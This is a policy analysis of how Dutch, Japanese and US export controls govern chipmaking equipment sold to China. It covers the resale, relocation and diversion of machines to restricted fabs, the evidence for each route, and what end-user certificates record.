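Dutch ministers describe their export control policy in the same terms each time. In May 2026, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the EU regulation was the leading legal framework, that the policy was neutral between countries, that officials judged every application on its merits, and that an export control was not an export ban. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) records these answers, along with Sjoerdsma's objection to the extraterritorial reach of the MATCH Act.

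These principles make it harder for the Netherlands to copy the American approach. US rules single out China and presume refusal for Chinese companies. A Dutch rule that named China would break with country-neutrality, and a general presumption of refusal would be hard to reconcile with case-by-case review. The difference may be smaller in practice. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government could start presuming refusal for certain applications without publishing the change, and the government's record on EUV amounts to a ban.

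A Dutch "global" licence covers a series of exports, so the government does not review the buyer afresh for each one. The foreign ministry said in written replies published by the Dutch public broadcaster NOS (2025) that 41 companies held 55 active global licences for China, in which it included Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Most of these licences name the permitted end users. Where a licence does not, the exporter does part of the checking itself and is barred from supplying military users. Dutch customs makes risk-based checks on shipments and periodically audits the companies, but these checks concern the exporter in the Netherlands, and customs would not learn from them that a scanner had left the fab named on the licence.

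### Parts, software and service

The Dutch government regains some control when a machine needs something from the Netherlands. Trade minister Klever said in October 2024 that exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for servicing controlled equipment had needed licences since September 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). The September 2024 change extended this requirement to the older scanners. Officials assess the goods, the declared use and the end user each time, and may approve the export.

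This gives the Netherlands influence over a resale it cannot license. ASML cannot legally supply a specially designed spare part to a new owner without naming that owner, so an unnamed owner would need an intermediary to give a false name. A licence for the original fab would not authorise delivery to the new one. Remote support can also count as an export if ASML sends controlled technology outside the EU, even over the telephone.

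The control has gaps. In November 2025, NOS asked the ministry for a yes or no on whether any company would need a licence to service equipment under the Dutch regulation. The ministry said only that its earlier answer still stood. That answer referred to "export for maintenance", which fits parts, software and technology better than an engineer's labour. The ministry also said that the controls did not cover some parts that a scanner needs to work. It argued that controlling these parts would achieve little because buyers can easily find them elsewhere. That may be right for a standard valve or cable, but it is less convincing for a part that only ASML supplies.

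### The deliveries to CETC and a Shenzhen institute

In 2024 ASML supplied a part used to adjust a chipmaking machine to the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group. The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur uncovered the delivery. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the Chongqing institute describes itself in its brochures as home to China's only national laboratory for military computer chips. The institute also worked on the Shenzhou spacecraft and the Tiangong space station.

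Nieuwsuur also found that ASML had delivered a DUV lithography machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy on 5 February 2024. The academy studies quantum sensing, a form of very precise measurement that could help to detect submarines. Dutch military intelligence had warned about Chinese interest in the technology. The programme's list of customers also included the chipmakers GTA Semiconductor, Si En and SMBC. GTA is part of another state defence group. Si En and SMBC, which is an SMIC company, are both on US sanctions lists.

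In replies that NOS (2025) published, ASML would not discuss individual customers, but said that the parts and materials on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic and needed no licence. It argued that a supplier cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, because national security is the job of governments. The ministry would not discuss individual companies either. It called deliveries to the Chinese defence industry undesirable, but said that export controls did not restrict goods outside the control lists.

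One reason is that the EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989. The Dual-Use Regulation can require a licence for unlisted goods with a military use if the destination is under an arms embargo, but the ministry said that the declaration does not meet the regulation's definition of one. Dutch companies therefore have no duty to report a suspected Chinese military use of uncontrolled goods, although the ministry said that they often report it anyway. They do have to report signs of a link to weapons of mass destruction.

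The Shenzhen machine is harder to assess because Nieuwsuur could not establish its model. In February 2024 the Dutch rule covered only the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, so a dry scanner or a 1980i would have needed no Dutch licence. The sale therefore may not have needed one, although Nieuwsuur told the ministry that DUV machines are export-controlled and that the ministry must have licensed it. If ASML meant its description of the list to include this delivery, the description does not fit a complete machine.

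Neither case is known to involve diversion. Nieuwsuur reported that ASML delivered directly to the organisations that wanted the goods. The CETC part still shows a limit on Dutch leverage, because if a known military institute can lawfully receive an uncontrolled part, so can a fab that has bought a second-hand scanner.

### Japan's 23 items and the buyer's promises

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in 2023. The trade ministry, METI, issued the rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 types for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection.

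Japan's lithography entry uses the same formula and 45 nm threshold as the Dutch rule, but has no overlay test. Japan therefore required licences for immersion scanners regardless of their overlay accuracy more than a year before the Netherlands controlled the 1980i. The list applies to all destinations, but the type of licence depends on the destination. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that exporters to friendly countries can use general licences that cover many shipments. Exports to China need either an individual licence or a special bulk licence, which is limited to a customer with whom the exporter has a continuing business relationship.

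Japanese licensing covers where a machine will be installed as well as who is buying it. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* lists plant layout drawings and an end-use certificate signed by the customer among the documents that can support an application. METI may therefore know where a machine was meant to be installed when it left Japan. Whether METI learns of a later sale depends on what the customer promised in the certificate, and METI has published more than one version of the certificate.

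Under one METI notice, an owner who passes an item to another company in the same country must get the new user to sign the same certificate. The old owner and the new user each keep one copy, and neither copy goes to METI. The procedure does not require the Japanese exporter's consent, but the owner must get that consent in writing before re-exporting the item to another country.

A stricter METI notice requires the exporter's written consent before any transfer of ownership or of the right to use the item. The owner must also send documents, such as a company registration, proving that the new user exists and showing what it does. A METI sample certificate takes a middle course, allowing ownership to pass only if the new owner accepts the same commitments. A Chinese fab that wants to sell a Tokyo Electron etching machine to its neighbour therefore has to check the certificate it signed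 to see whether it needs the exporter's consent or only a signature from the buyer.

Even the stricter version is not a transfer licence in the American sense. *誓約書制度見直しに関する要望等* (2015), by CISTEC, Japan's export control information centre, describes 2012 reforms that made the consent procedure a condition of the exporter's licence and limited it to re-export by the end user and resale by dealers who hold goods in stock. METI can therefore punish a Japanese exporter who ignores the condition. But a Chinese owner who never asks for consent breaks a promise to the supplier, and METI would have to respond through that supplier or through later licence applications.

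Machine tools have a similar certificate system, and under guidance from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024), users' commitments continue until they use up or scrap the machine. If they resell it, the guidance requires them to explain the commitments to the purchaser and make sure the purchaser understands. This works only if every seller in the chain does so. METI's notices also single out uses in weapons of mass destruction and arms, so a new owner could sign in good faith and then make advanced chips for phones.

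Japan also has less legal control over people than the United States does. Hogan Lovells notes that the Japanese law does not regulate Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in another country's chip industry. A Japanese engineer living in Shanghai could help install a resold machine without needing METI's permission.

### Why US law stands back

US jurisdiction over a foreign-made machine depends partly on its American content. For most goods going to China, the EAR apply if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the value. In October 2023 BIS lowered that threshold to zero for a class of immersion scanner that includes the 1980i, if the machine was intended for making advanced chips. But under section 734.4(a)(3), the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has the item on its own control list.

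The Netherlands met that condition in September 2024. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) said the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for export licences for the 1970i and 1980i. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

That description was fair for new shipments, but the change was probably more important for machines already in China. Before the change, a Chinese fab that sold a 1980i to an advanced logic plant would have needed a BIS licence, because the EAR cover transfers within China. The Dutch rule that replaced the American one does not apply beyond the EU's border. Since the exception depends on where the machine was first exported from, it seems to apply to later resales too, including that of a 1980i that arrived before September 2024. The 25% threshold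 remains, but ASML's switch to Dutch licences implies that the 1980i falls below it.

BIS's equipment rule of December 2024 extended US jurisdiction to many more foreign-made machines, partly through the special rule for companies marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List, but it exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption was a reasonable arrangement with allies that had their own controls, and it spared ASML and Tokyo Electron from having to satisfy two governments over the same sale.

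The exemption may not cover a resale inside China, because it applies to machines coming from an allied country, and a scanner sold by one Chinese fab to another is not coming from the Netherlands. BIS could therefore argue that a transfer to a Footnote 5 company needs a licence. The seller could reply that BIS left the machine to Dutch control when it entered China. BIS's argument fits the purpose of the rule more closely, but it would revive US claims over Dutch machines, and the Dutch government objects to those claims.

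### An NXT:1980i changes hands

Suppose ASML delivers an NXT:1980i in March 2025 to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips. ASML's Dutch licence names the fab, which has promised not to pass the machine on. In December 2026 the fab sells the machine to a company on the Entity List, which installs it on a 7 nm line.

| Who | Authority over the resale | Leverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch government | None over either Chinese company; it can enforce licence conditions against ASML | It can refuse licences for new scanners, specially designed parts, software and upgrades |
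| European Commission | None | Little, because licensing is a national power |
| US government | Doubtful, but stronger if the buyer carries Footnote 5 | It can put the seller on the Entity List and block American machines and parts |
| Japanese government | None over a Dutch machine | It can refuse licences for controlled Japanese equipment that either fab needs |
| ASML | Whatever its contract with the first fab provides | It can decline to supply or service the scanner |
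| Chinese government | Full authority over both companies | It has no apparent reason to stop the sale |

The Dutch government can do almost nothing about the sale itself. It has more power over what happens to the machine afterwards, but it must first learn of the sale. If the buyer asked ASML for help, ASML could tell from the serial number that the scanner belonged elsewhere. A buyer with its own engineers and a stock of parts might not ask for months or years. It could also send its requests through the first fab, so that every licence application still carried the approved name.

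If ASML had delivered the scanner to a mature-node fab in early 2024, the sale would have needed no Dutch licence. The Dutch government would therefore have no licence conditions to enforce, and the buyer would be bound only by whatever it had promised ASML. This is true of many 1980i scanners, because Chinese orders rose sharply before the September 2024 rule. The Dutch government could still refuse licences for specially designed parts.

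The first fab might also keep the scanner and start making 7 nm chips itself. A promise not to resell would not prevent this. The fab would violate its declaration only if the declaration had limited the machine to older chips. Its requests for parts would still come from the right company at the right address.

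## How machines reach restricted fabs

Resale, as in the last example, is only one way for a restricted fab to get foreign equipment, and probably not the main one. Restricted Chinese companies have bought a great deal of it directly from the toolmakers, either under licence or in sales that needed no licence. A stricter rule on transfers inside China would not affect those purchases, because the machines went straight from the maker to the fab that uses them.

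### Direct sales to restricted companies

The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from the five toolmakers. It counted a customer as restricted if the customer or a known parent was on one of three US lists: the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the same five restricted companies were among each toolmaker's top 30 customers in China. They were SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC and three newer fabs, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. At four of the toolmakers, 45% of Chinese revenue over those years came from companies that had been restricted by February 2025.

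Many of these customers were not yet restricted when they bought their tools. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to customers that were already restricted at the time of sale, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and the three American toolmakers sold them $786 million between them. These sales totalled about $5 billion, or 13% of what China paid the five companies that year. The American sales had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the Dutch and Japanese sales had more than tripled. ASML and Tokyo Electron did not need an American licence for most of their sales to restricted customers.

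BIS's early licensing of sales to SMIC was permissive. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it said it would refuse licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Few machines fit that description. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), nearly all equipment that works at 10 nm also works at 14 nm, and fabs sometimes reuse more than 90% of their machines between those nodes. Applicants pointed this out, and BIS frequently approved the sales.

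Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US government approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. That is more than all of China paid the five toolmakers in 2024, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on shipments. After August 2021, BIS typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced sites. But CSIS concluded that under the earlier controls, SMIC could still legally acquire everything it needed for 7 nm. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, three months before the first China-wide equipment controls, so those chips are not evidence of diversion.

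A fab can also move in or out of the restricted group when BIS changes a definition. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), gives the example of CXMT. The original 2022 rules covered CXMT's most advanced DRAM process. In 2023 BIS changed how it calculated half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating lines, and the process fell just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. BIS rewrote the DRAM definition again in December 2024.

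### Sister companies and new fabs

The Shenzhen city government owns the fabs PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure through a single investment company, which also owns the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier. PXW and Pengxinxu work on logic chips and SwaySure on DRAM. BIS listed PXW in December 2022 and the other two in December 2024. During the two years between, Pengxinxu and SwaySure could buy many American machines without the licence PXW needed, unless the rule on advanced production applied.

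The House Select Committee on the CCP describes all three as part of a network of fabs that Huawei directs. The common owner and the purchases are well documented. Huawei's control is harder to prove, because Huawei can shape what a fab makes without owning shares in it. Patel and colleagues, working partly from a corporate family tree they called incomplete, estimated that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, with more than half going to American companies.

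An estimate of that size is plausible. Lam Research alone earned $3.7 billion in 2024 from Chinese companies that had been restricted by February 2025, though this includes sales to customers outside the network. The total depends on which fabs the analysts assign to Huawei.

Lam's figures also show how quickly sales can shift from one set of fabs to another. Customers that were already restricted provided 29% of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The House Select Committee on the CCP suggested that Lam may have redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers, but did not claim that the sales broke the law. Some of the increase may reflect construction schedules, since a new fab buys most of its equipment before it opens.

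Even if the affiliates rule returns in January 2027, it would address only part of this problem, because a listed company need not own its substitute. PXW, for example, does not own SwaySure. CXMT and Changxin Jidian are a similar pair in the memory industry. They have the same ultimate owner, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that they support each other's work. Changxin Jidian was unrestricted in October 2025 and bought from all five toolmakers.

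A more serious allegation appears in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024), where unnamed industry sources say that YMTC's network still obtained most American equipment after YMTC's 2022 listing. They say it bought through shell companies, and the most important buyer was arguably XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that makes memory chips. XMC may have bought the machines lawfully if it installed them in its own fab and described their use truthfully, but buying them for YMTC and hiding this from the suppliers would be diversion. The sources spoke of deceiving American exporters, which points to diversion, but they gave no public list of machines.

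BIS listed XMC that month, judging that it posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in advanced production. The wording does not accuse XMC of passing machines to YMTC. XMC was one of 140 companies that BIS added at the time. Sixteen companies, including SMIC affiliates, SwaySure and PXW, received the Footnote 5 designation, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

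BIS also gave suppliers new "red flags" to look for. Two of them, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, concern substitute buyers. One is a new customer that shares senior managers or leading engineers with a listed company. The other is a new customer that orders something designed for a former customer that BIS has since listed. The supplier must resolve the concern before going ahead. Without a red flag or a specific rule, it can generally rely on what the customer says. Suppliers that follow this guidance should catch a careless substitution, but a well-staffed new company with its own engineers and a plausible mature-node plan might raise neither flag.

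### Resale and relocation between fabs

Public evidence that machines move between fabs after delivery consists mainly of allegations. SemiAnalysis analysts alleged that SMIC bought deposition, etching and inspection machines for 28 nm lines, lied to the toolmakers about how it would use them, and sent them to 7 nm lines. CSIS quoted the allegation and thought that BIS's new red flags showed the US government gave it some credence. BIS evidently considered such conduct possible, but it did not publish a finding that SMIC had done it.

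Patel and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the buyer has a machine delivered to a warehouse and later moves it into any fab, restricted or not. They do not identify a specific machine, date or receiving fab. Their account may come from people who know the business, but outsiders cannot check it.

The high rate of reuse between nodes makes the allegation believable, and SMIC had an obvious motive. But SMIC also needed mature equipment. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and earned a record $3 billion. If SMIC had bought large numbers of machines under a false pretext, its older lines would probably have had less work. But the utilisation figure covers the whole company and would not reveal a few dozen machines on the wrong line.

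A sale between two unrelated companies should leave more evidence than a move within SMIC, because it requires a contract and a payment. There is no well-documented public example of such a sale delivering a foreign machine to a restricted Chinese fab. Such sales may be rare, or Chinese companies' contracts may be hard for foreign investigators to obtain.

### Hua Hong's move to 7 nm

Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai is the best-reported case of a permitted fab moving to advanced production. Reuters first reported it in March 2026, and Dawn republished the full text as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). The report relies entirely on unnamed sources, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

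Four people said that Hua Hong had developed advanced manufacturing technology and that its subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7 nm process. Three said that Huawei had worked with Hua Hong on it. Two said the planned output was a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. One said that Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips that has been on a US blacklist since 2023, was using the line to make a first prototype of a design. Another source said that research at Fab 6 began in 2025 with help from Chinese equipment suppliers, including SiCarrier. Hua Hong, Huali and Huawei did not respond to requests for comment.

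Commercial production was less certain. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, so Huali does not seem to have reached large-scale output by then. Huawei had reason to want a second supplier because SMIC was close to full capacity. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cites a report that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. The BIS letters of April 2026 show that US officials took the development seriously, but they do not confirm how much Fab 6 was producing.

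Reuters could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved. The lithography machines are almost certainly foreign, because China had no commercially viable immersion scanner of its own as of October 2025. SMIC uses ASML's immersion machines for 7 nm. ASML told Reuters it does not comment on deliveries. Huali could have combined foreign etching and deposition machines from its 28 nm and 22 nm lines with new Chinese ones. The 90% reuse rate applies to neighbouring nodes, so a jump from 22 nm to 7 nm probably requires more new equipment.

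Even if Huali used its existing machines, only part of the conversion might be unlawful. Changing the use of an American etching machine probably requires a US licence, but changing the use of an ASML scanner probably doesn't require a Dutch one.

BIS accepted some of this risk when it wrote the December 2024 controls. It left machines in the 3B993 and 3B994 categories out of the country-wide licence requirement because, it said, they "also have legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". BIS also let XMC keep buying less sensitive equipment for older chips under a special exception. XMC had publicly planned a large expansion in high-bandwidth memory, and CSIS warned that it, or any other fab with the exception, could buy machines for permitted production and repurpose them later. This was a prediction about XMC, but the case of Fab 6 suggests that the general concern was sound.

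### SMIC's connected buildings

A wafer bridge is an enclosed link between two buildings, with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. Patel and colleagues identified one connecting an SMIC fab that made advanced logic chips to another that officially ran only older processes. They argued that the bridge turned the two fabs into a single cleanroom for production purposes. SMIC could then process an advanced wafer on a machine in the older-process fab without moving the machine.

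The bridge is the best-supported part of this account because other analysts can look for it in images. Claims about what crosses it are inferences. A chipmaker could connect its buildings for ordinary reasons, such as balancing work between two mature lines or sharing inspection equipment. Patel and colleagues found it implausible that SMIC shared nothing with the advanced line, and SMIC probably does share some machines, but they published no record of a 7 nm wafer in the second building.

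They also wrote that the second building was free to import equipment useful for both old and new processes. However, SMIC was on the Entity List, so American suppliers generally needed a licence. Until December 2024, though, BIS reviewed most SMIC applications case by case. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's data, a second toolmaker applied for 66 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and September 2024, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. Many Dutch and Japanese machines needed no US licence.

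John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, complained that BIS's December 2024 rules still treated connected SMIC buildings differently. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* reports that the bridge joins SN1, SMIC's most advanced fab in Shanghai, to Fab 1, which makes older chips on 200 mm wafers. The article may have confused two buildings, because advanced lines use 300 mm wafers, which a machine set up for 200 mm wafers cannot normally process. If the article is right, the bridge would be of little use for sharing Fab 1's existing machines, although SMIC might still order 300 mm equipment in the older fab's name.

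BIS now has a red flag for connected buildings. If a bridge, tunnel or other link joins a mature fab to an advanced one, BIS treats them as a single facility and requires the supplier to have a licence for both, unless it has issued an advisory opinion confirming that the mature fab's process is not advanced. CSIS notes that BIS generally decides these opinions alone and does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how many connected fabs have one. The fab could also change its process after BIS issues the opinion.

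The red flag does not cover neighbours without a physical link. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to show that Pengjin, an unlisted start-up working with the semiconductor gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. They also found a new fab belonging to another unlisted company, Pensun, next to SMIC. They suspected both existed partly to import equipment for their neighbours. The images are evidence of the locations but not of this motive. Chip companies often build close together to share power, water, chemical suppliers and skilled workers, so proximity is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of diversion.

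### Distributors and contractors

Toolmakers usually install chipmaking machines themselves and often customise them for the buyer, so an order from a distributor with no factory is suspicious. The distributor cannot be the final user. BIS made such orders a red flag in December 2024 and requires the supplier to identify the final user. Contractors building a fab also buy pumps, pipes or control equipment that they will not use themselves, but they have a more convincing reason to buy for someone else.

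The evidence for this route is stronger than for most, because of the BIS penalty against Exyte. Industry sources described shell companies to CSIS that may have worked in a similar way, but interviews with unnamed sources are weaker evidence than an enforcement case with named parties.

A local intermediary can act lawfully if it identifies the user and any necessary licence covers the transaction. The risk is that the toolmaker does not know who the intermediary supplies. A complete machine's destination is harder to hide, because somebody has to install and calibrate the machine, and the maker's engineers would normally see the building. An intermediary is more useful for hiding the destination of parts that a fab's own staff can fit.

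### The second-hand market

Used machines present a similar problem, but they pass through more owners. A fab that closes or modernises can sell its equipment, and the buyer need not contact the original maker. One of BIS's older red flags is a customer who declines routine installation or training, but a toolmaker would not see this in a sale between two other companies.

No public case traces a used machine from a mature Chinese fab to a restricted one. Two of BIS's newer red flags are relevant because they cover requests to service a machine that has a doubtful licence history or that a third party has altered for a more advanced use. Officials may have written them in response to real cases or as a precaution. They would help only if the new owner sought service from a company that follows US rules.

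Much of the trade in used chipmaking equipment is probably lawful, so investigators without a register of owners would have to pick out a rare unlawful sale from many ordinary ones.

### Parts and data for Chinese toolmakers

A fab can also help Chinese toolmakers replace foreign suppliers by giving them spare parts to study or letting them compare their machines with foreign ones. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine beside a foreign one and constantly run the same experiments on both. The domestic maker can then adjust its machine until the results match. The foreign machine stays in place and may continue to make ordinary wafers.

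There is some evidence of close cooperation. CSIS cites a 2021 *Nikkei Asia* report that YMTC had more than 800 staff working full-time on removing American technology from its supply chain. Industry sources told CSIS that YMTC also studied who supplied the American toolmakers and tried to buy directly from the foreign ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that SMIC was testing a prototype DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary. Neither testing a Chinese prototype nor buying an uncontrolled part from a Japanese or German company is diversion.

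A fab would clearly need a US licence to sell SiCarrier an American component on the control list for use in building machines. It is less clear whether it would need one to run comparison tests on a machine it already owned, since the machine would still be making chips for the same owner.

CSIS wrote in December 2024 that US allies had not matched American restrictions on supplying components to Chinese equipment companies, which it considered a serious gap. A Chinese toolmaker may therefore be able to lawfully buy parts from abroad that it would otherwise need a local fab to divert. Buying lawfully is usually better for the toolmaker because it provides documentation, a warranty and a steady supply.

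### The routes compared

The table summarises the law as of December 2026. The US column covers only items subject to the EAR, and "sensitive machines" means the 3B001 and 3B002 types that need a licence for any transfer inside China. "Advanced use" means the production of advanced-node chips.

| Route | US licence? | Dutch or Japanese licence? | Who would apply | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
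| Purchase by an unlisted affiliate or new company | Yes for sensitive machines, for advanced use, or if the seller does not know what the fab makes; otherwise often no | Yes for listed machines at export | The toolmaker or other exporter | Order, customs record, installation report, company register |
| Resale or relocation between fabs | Yes for a listed buyer or advanced use, and for any resale of a sensitive machine | No; a Japanese certificate may require the exporter's consent to a resale | The Chinese owner | Contract and payment for a resale; perhaps only a transport record for a move within one company |
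| A permitted fab moves to advanced production | Probably yes, on the plain reading | No for the change of use; yes for new controlled parts or upgrades | The fab | New masks and recipes, orders for extra machines, the chips themselves |
| Permitted and restricted lines on one site | Yes for supplies to a connected building, unless BIS has confirmed its older process; yes for advanced use | Only for new exports of controlled items | The supplier for new items; the fab for a change of use | A visible bridge, and wafer records inside the company |
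| Distributor or contractor | Depends on the item, the final user and the use | Yes for listed items at export; no for a later sale in China, though a Japanese certificate may restrict it | The exporter, then the intermediary | Two sets of invoices, and delivery to a company without a fab |
| Second-hand sale | As for resale | Yes if a listed machine leaves the country; no for a sale inside China | The owner or dealer | Dealer's records and the serial number |
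| Parts passed to Chinese toolmakers | Yes for items on the control list; yes for any item if the recipient's Entity List entry covers it | Yes for listed parts at export; no inside China | The exporter, or the fab that passes on the part | Spare-part orders, or foreign parts inside a Chinese machine |

### Estimating diversion without a count

No government or research group has published a count of diverted machines. The toolmakers' sales figures are the most reliable numbers, but they identify only the first customer. Analysts estimate what happened to the machines afterwards from chip output, trade data or satellite images, each of which leaves a large gap.

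Chip output can reveal that an advanced line exists, but using it to estimate the number of machines is much harder. Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the highest estimate depends on a stockpile linked to a foundry's possible export violation, and the same analysis projects that production will fall to around 300,000 in 2026. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through intermediaries, so some Huawei chips are not evidence of equipment in China. For the rest, an analyst must guess the yield, and a fab needs twice as many wafers at a 20% yield as at 40% to produce the same number of good chips.

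In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm with over a hundred DUV scanners, which implies very roughly one scanner for every thousand monthly wafers. In December 2024, CSIS put SMIC's actual 7 nm output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month. At that rate, SMIC would have needed perhaps 10 to 30 scanners, far fewer than it already owned in early 2023. It therefore did not need scanners from another company to reach its known output, though it may have needed other types of machine.

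Small diversions are hard to detect. Huali would need only a handful of scanners to make the few thousand wafers a month it plans, while ASML sold about 250 lithography systems to Chinese customers in 2024 alone. Even an exact count of Huali's chips would not show whether the scanners that made them had always been in Fab 6.

Trade data are better for tracking what China buys. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200% after the first quarter of 2022. The global average for ASML's non-EUV systems rose by roughly 20% over the two years to early 2024. Rhodium attributed most of the difference to a shift towards more advanced machines. For example, at invented prices of $10 million for a basic machine and $60 million for an immersion scanner, the average triples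 from $15 million to $45 million if scanners go from one in ten imports to seven in ten.

The increase in equipment imports was especially strong in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where SMIC and the Huawei-linked fabs have their advanced projects. This is consistent with stockpiling for advanced production, but Shanghai also has large mature-node fabs, including Hua Hong's. Rhodium found that imports peaked in late 2023 and levelled off in 2024, as Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, so much of the increase may have been a lawful rush to buy before the rules changed. Customs data can help estimate how many capable machines entered a region, but they do not record whether a machine later moved to another fab.

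Satellite images reliably show where buildings are, how far construction has progressed and some physical links between fabs. Analysts can combine them with company registers to find an unlisted fab beside a listed one, as Patel and colleagues did in Shenzhen. The images don't show what is under the roof, so analysts can't use them to identify a scanner or the wafers it is processing. To show that a particular machine had been diverted, an investigator would need to match its serial number to its original buyer and to the production line where it now runs, using company records or information from someone who had been inside the fab.

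## What import certificates and end-user statements prove

To show that a machine is in the wrong fab, investigators need a record of where it was meant to go. Exporters collect such records before they ship because licensing officials want a signed account of who will use a controlled machine and for what. An end-user statement is the buyer's own declaration. An import certificate comes from the buyer's government, which confirms that it knows about the planned import. In a delivery verification, customs later confirms that the goods arrived.

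China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, issues a hybrid of an import certificate and an end-user statement, which is also called an End-User Statement. The importer signs it, and a ministry official signs and seals it.

| Document | Who signs | What it records | Promise about resale | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own statement to a US exporter | The purchaser and the company that receives the goods | The buyer's account of the transaction | The signatory must send a new statement if facts or intentions change | The exporter |
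| Import certificate | The importer and its government | The goods the importer plans to bring in | No re-export or diversion without the importing government's permission | The exporter |
| Delivery verification | Customs in the importing country | The arrival of the goods | None | The exporting country's licensing authority |
| MOFCOM End-User Statement | The importer and a ministry official | Importer, exporter, end user, end use, goods, quantity and value | None among the contents that US rules prescribe | The exporter |
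| Japanese end-use certificate | The end user | Exporter, buyer, consignee, goods and use | Depends on the version | The buyer and the exporter, who presents it to the trade ministry, METI |

### A system for allies

Import certificates and delivery verifications date from the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted strategic exports through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, and worried that goods sold to a friendly country would end up in a hostile one. BIS's *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) describes the procedure. The exporter asked the importer for a certificate. The importer applied to its own government, promising to bring the goods into the country and not to re-export or otherwise divert them without that government's permission. The government certified the form,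 and the importer sent it to the exporter. If the exporting country also wanted a delivery verification, the importer took evidence of the goods' arrival to customs and sent the certified form to the exporter, who passed it to the licensing authority.

This suited a group of allies. If a West German company had tried to resell an American machine to East Germany, the West German government would have had its own reasons to stop the sale, and it would have known from the certificate that the machine was in the country.

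COCOM disbanded on 31 March 1994, but the certificates remained in use. By 2014 BIS thought they did little good. An import certificate contained no statement of how the end user would use the goods, and a delivery verification gave less assurance than a visit by an official. Many other countries had stopped asking their exporters for certificates, so the requirement also put American companies at a disadvantage.

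BIS dropped both documents from its licensing requirements in March 2015. One company objected that an importing government that issues a certificate takes responsibility for any later export of the goods. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2015) that this overstated the certificate's purpose, which was only to notify the importing government of a planned import.

BIS kept some requirements for government paperwork, including the MOFCOM statement. It still requires import certificates for firearms going to much of the Americas, and exporters of many controlled goods to Hong Kong must hold a copy of the Hong Kong import licence or a government statement that the goods do not need one. The US government also kept a procedure for American importers whose foreign suppliers ask for a certificate or a delivery verification. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Extends Import Delivery Proof for Key Goods* reports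 that only about 21 businesses use delivery verification.

### How the MOFCOM statement works

Suppose an American toolmaker wants to sell a $4 million etching machine in the sensitive 3B001 category to a mature-node fab in Wuxi. Section 748.10 of the EAR applies, and the steps below follow BIS's May 2026 text.

The toolmaker asks the importer to obtain the statement, and the importer applies to MOFCOM's export control division in Beijing. The statement must name the importer, exporter, end user and end use, and describe the goods with their quantity and dollar value. The toolmaker can apply for its US licence while it waits, but it cannot ship until it has a copy of the statement. It keeps the copy on file and has to send it to BIS only if BIS asks, so BIS may well approve the sale without having seen it.

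The prescribed contents do not include the machine's serial number or the address of the building where it will run, both of which would help to trace it. The end user also does not have to sign the document. If the fab buys through a separate import company, that company and the ministry sign it.

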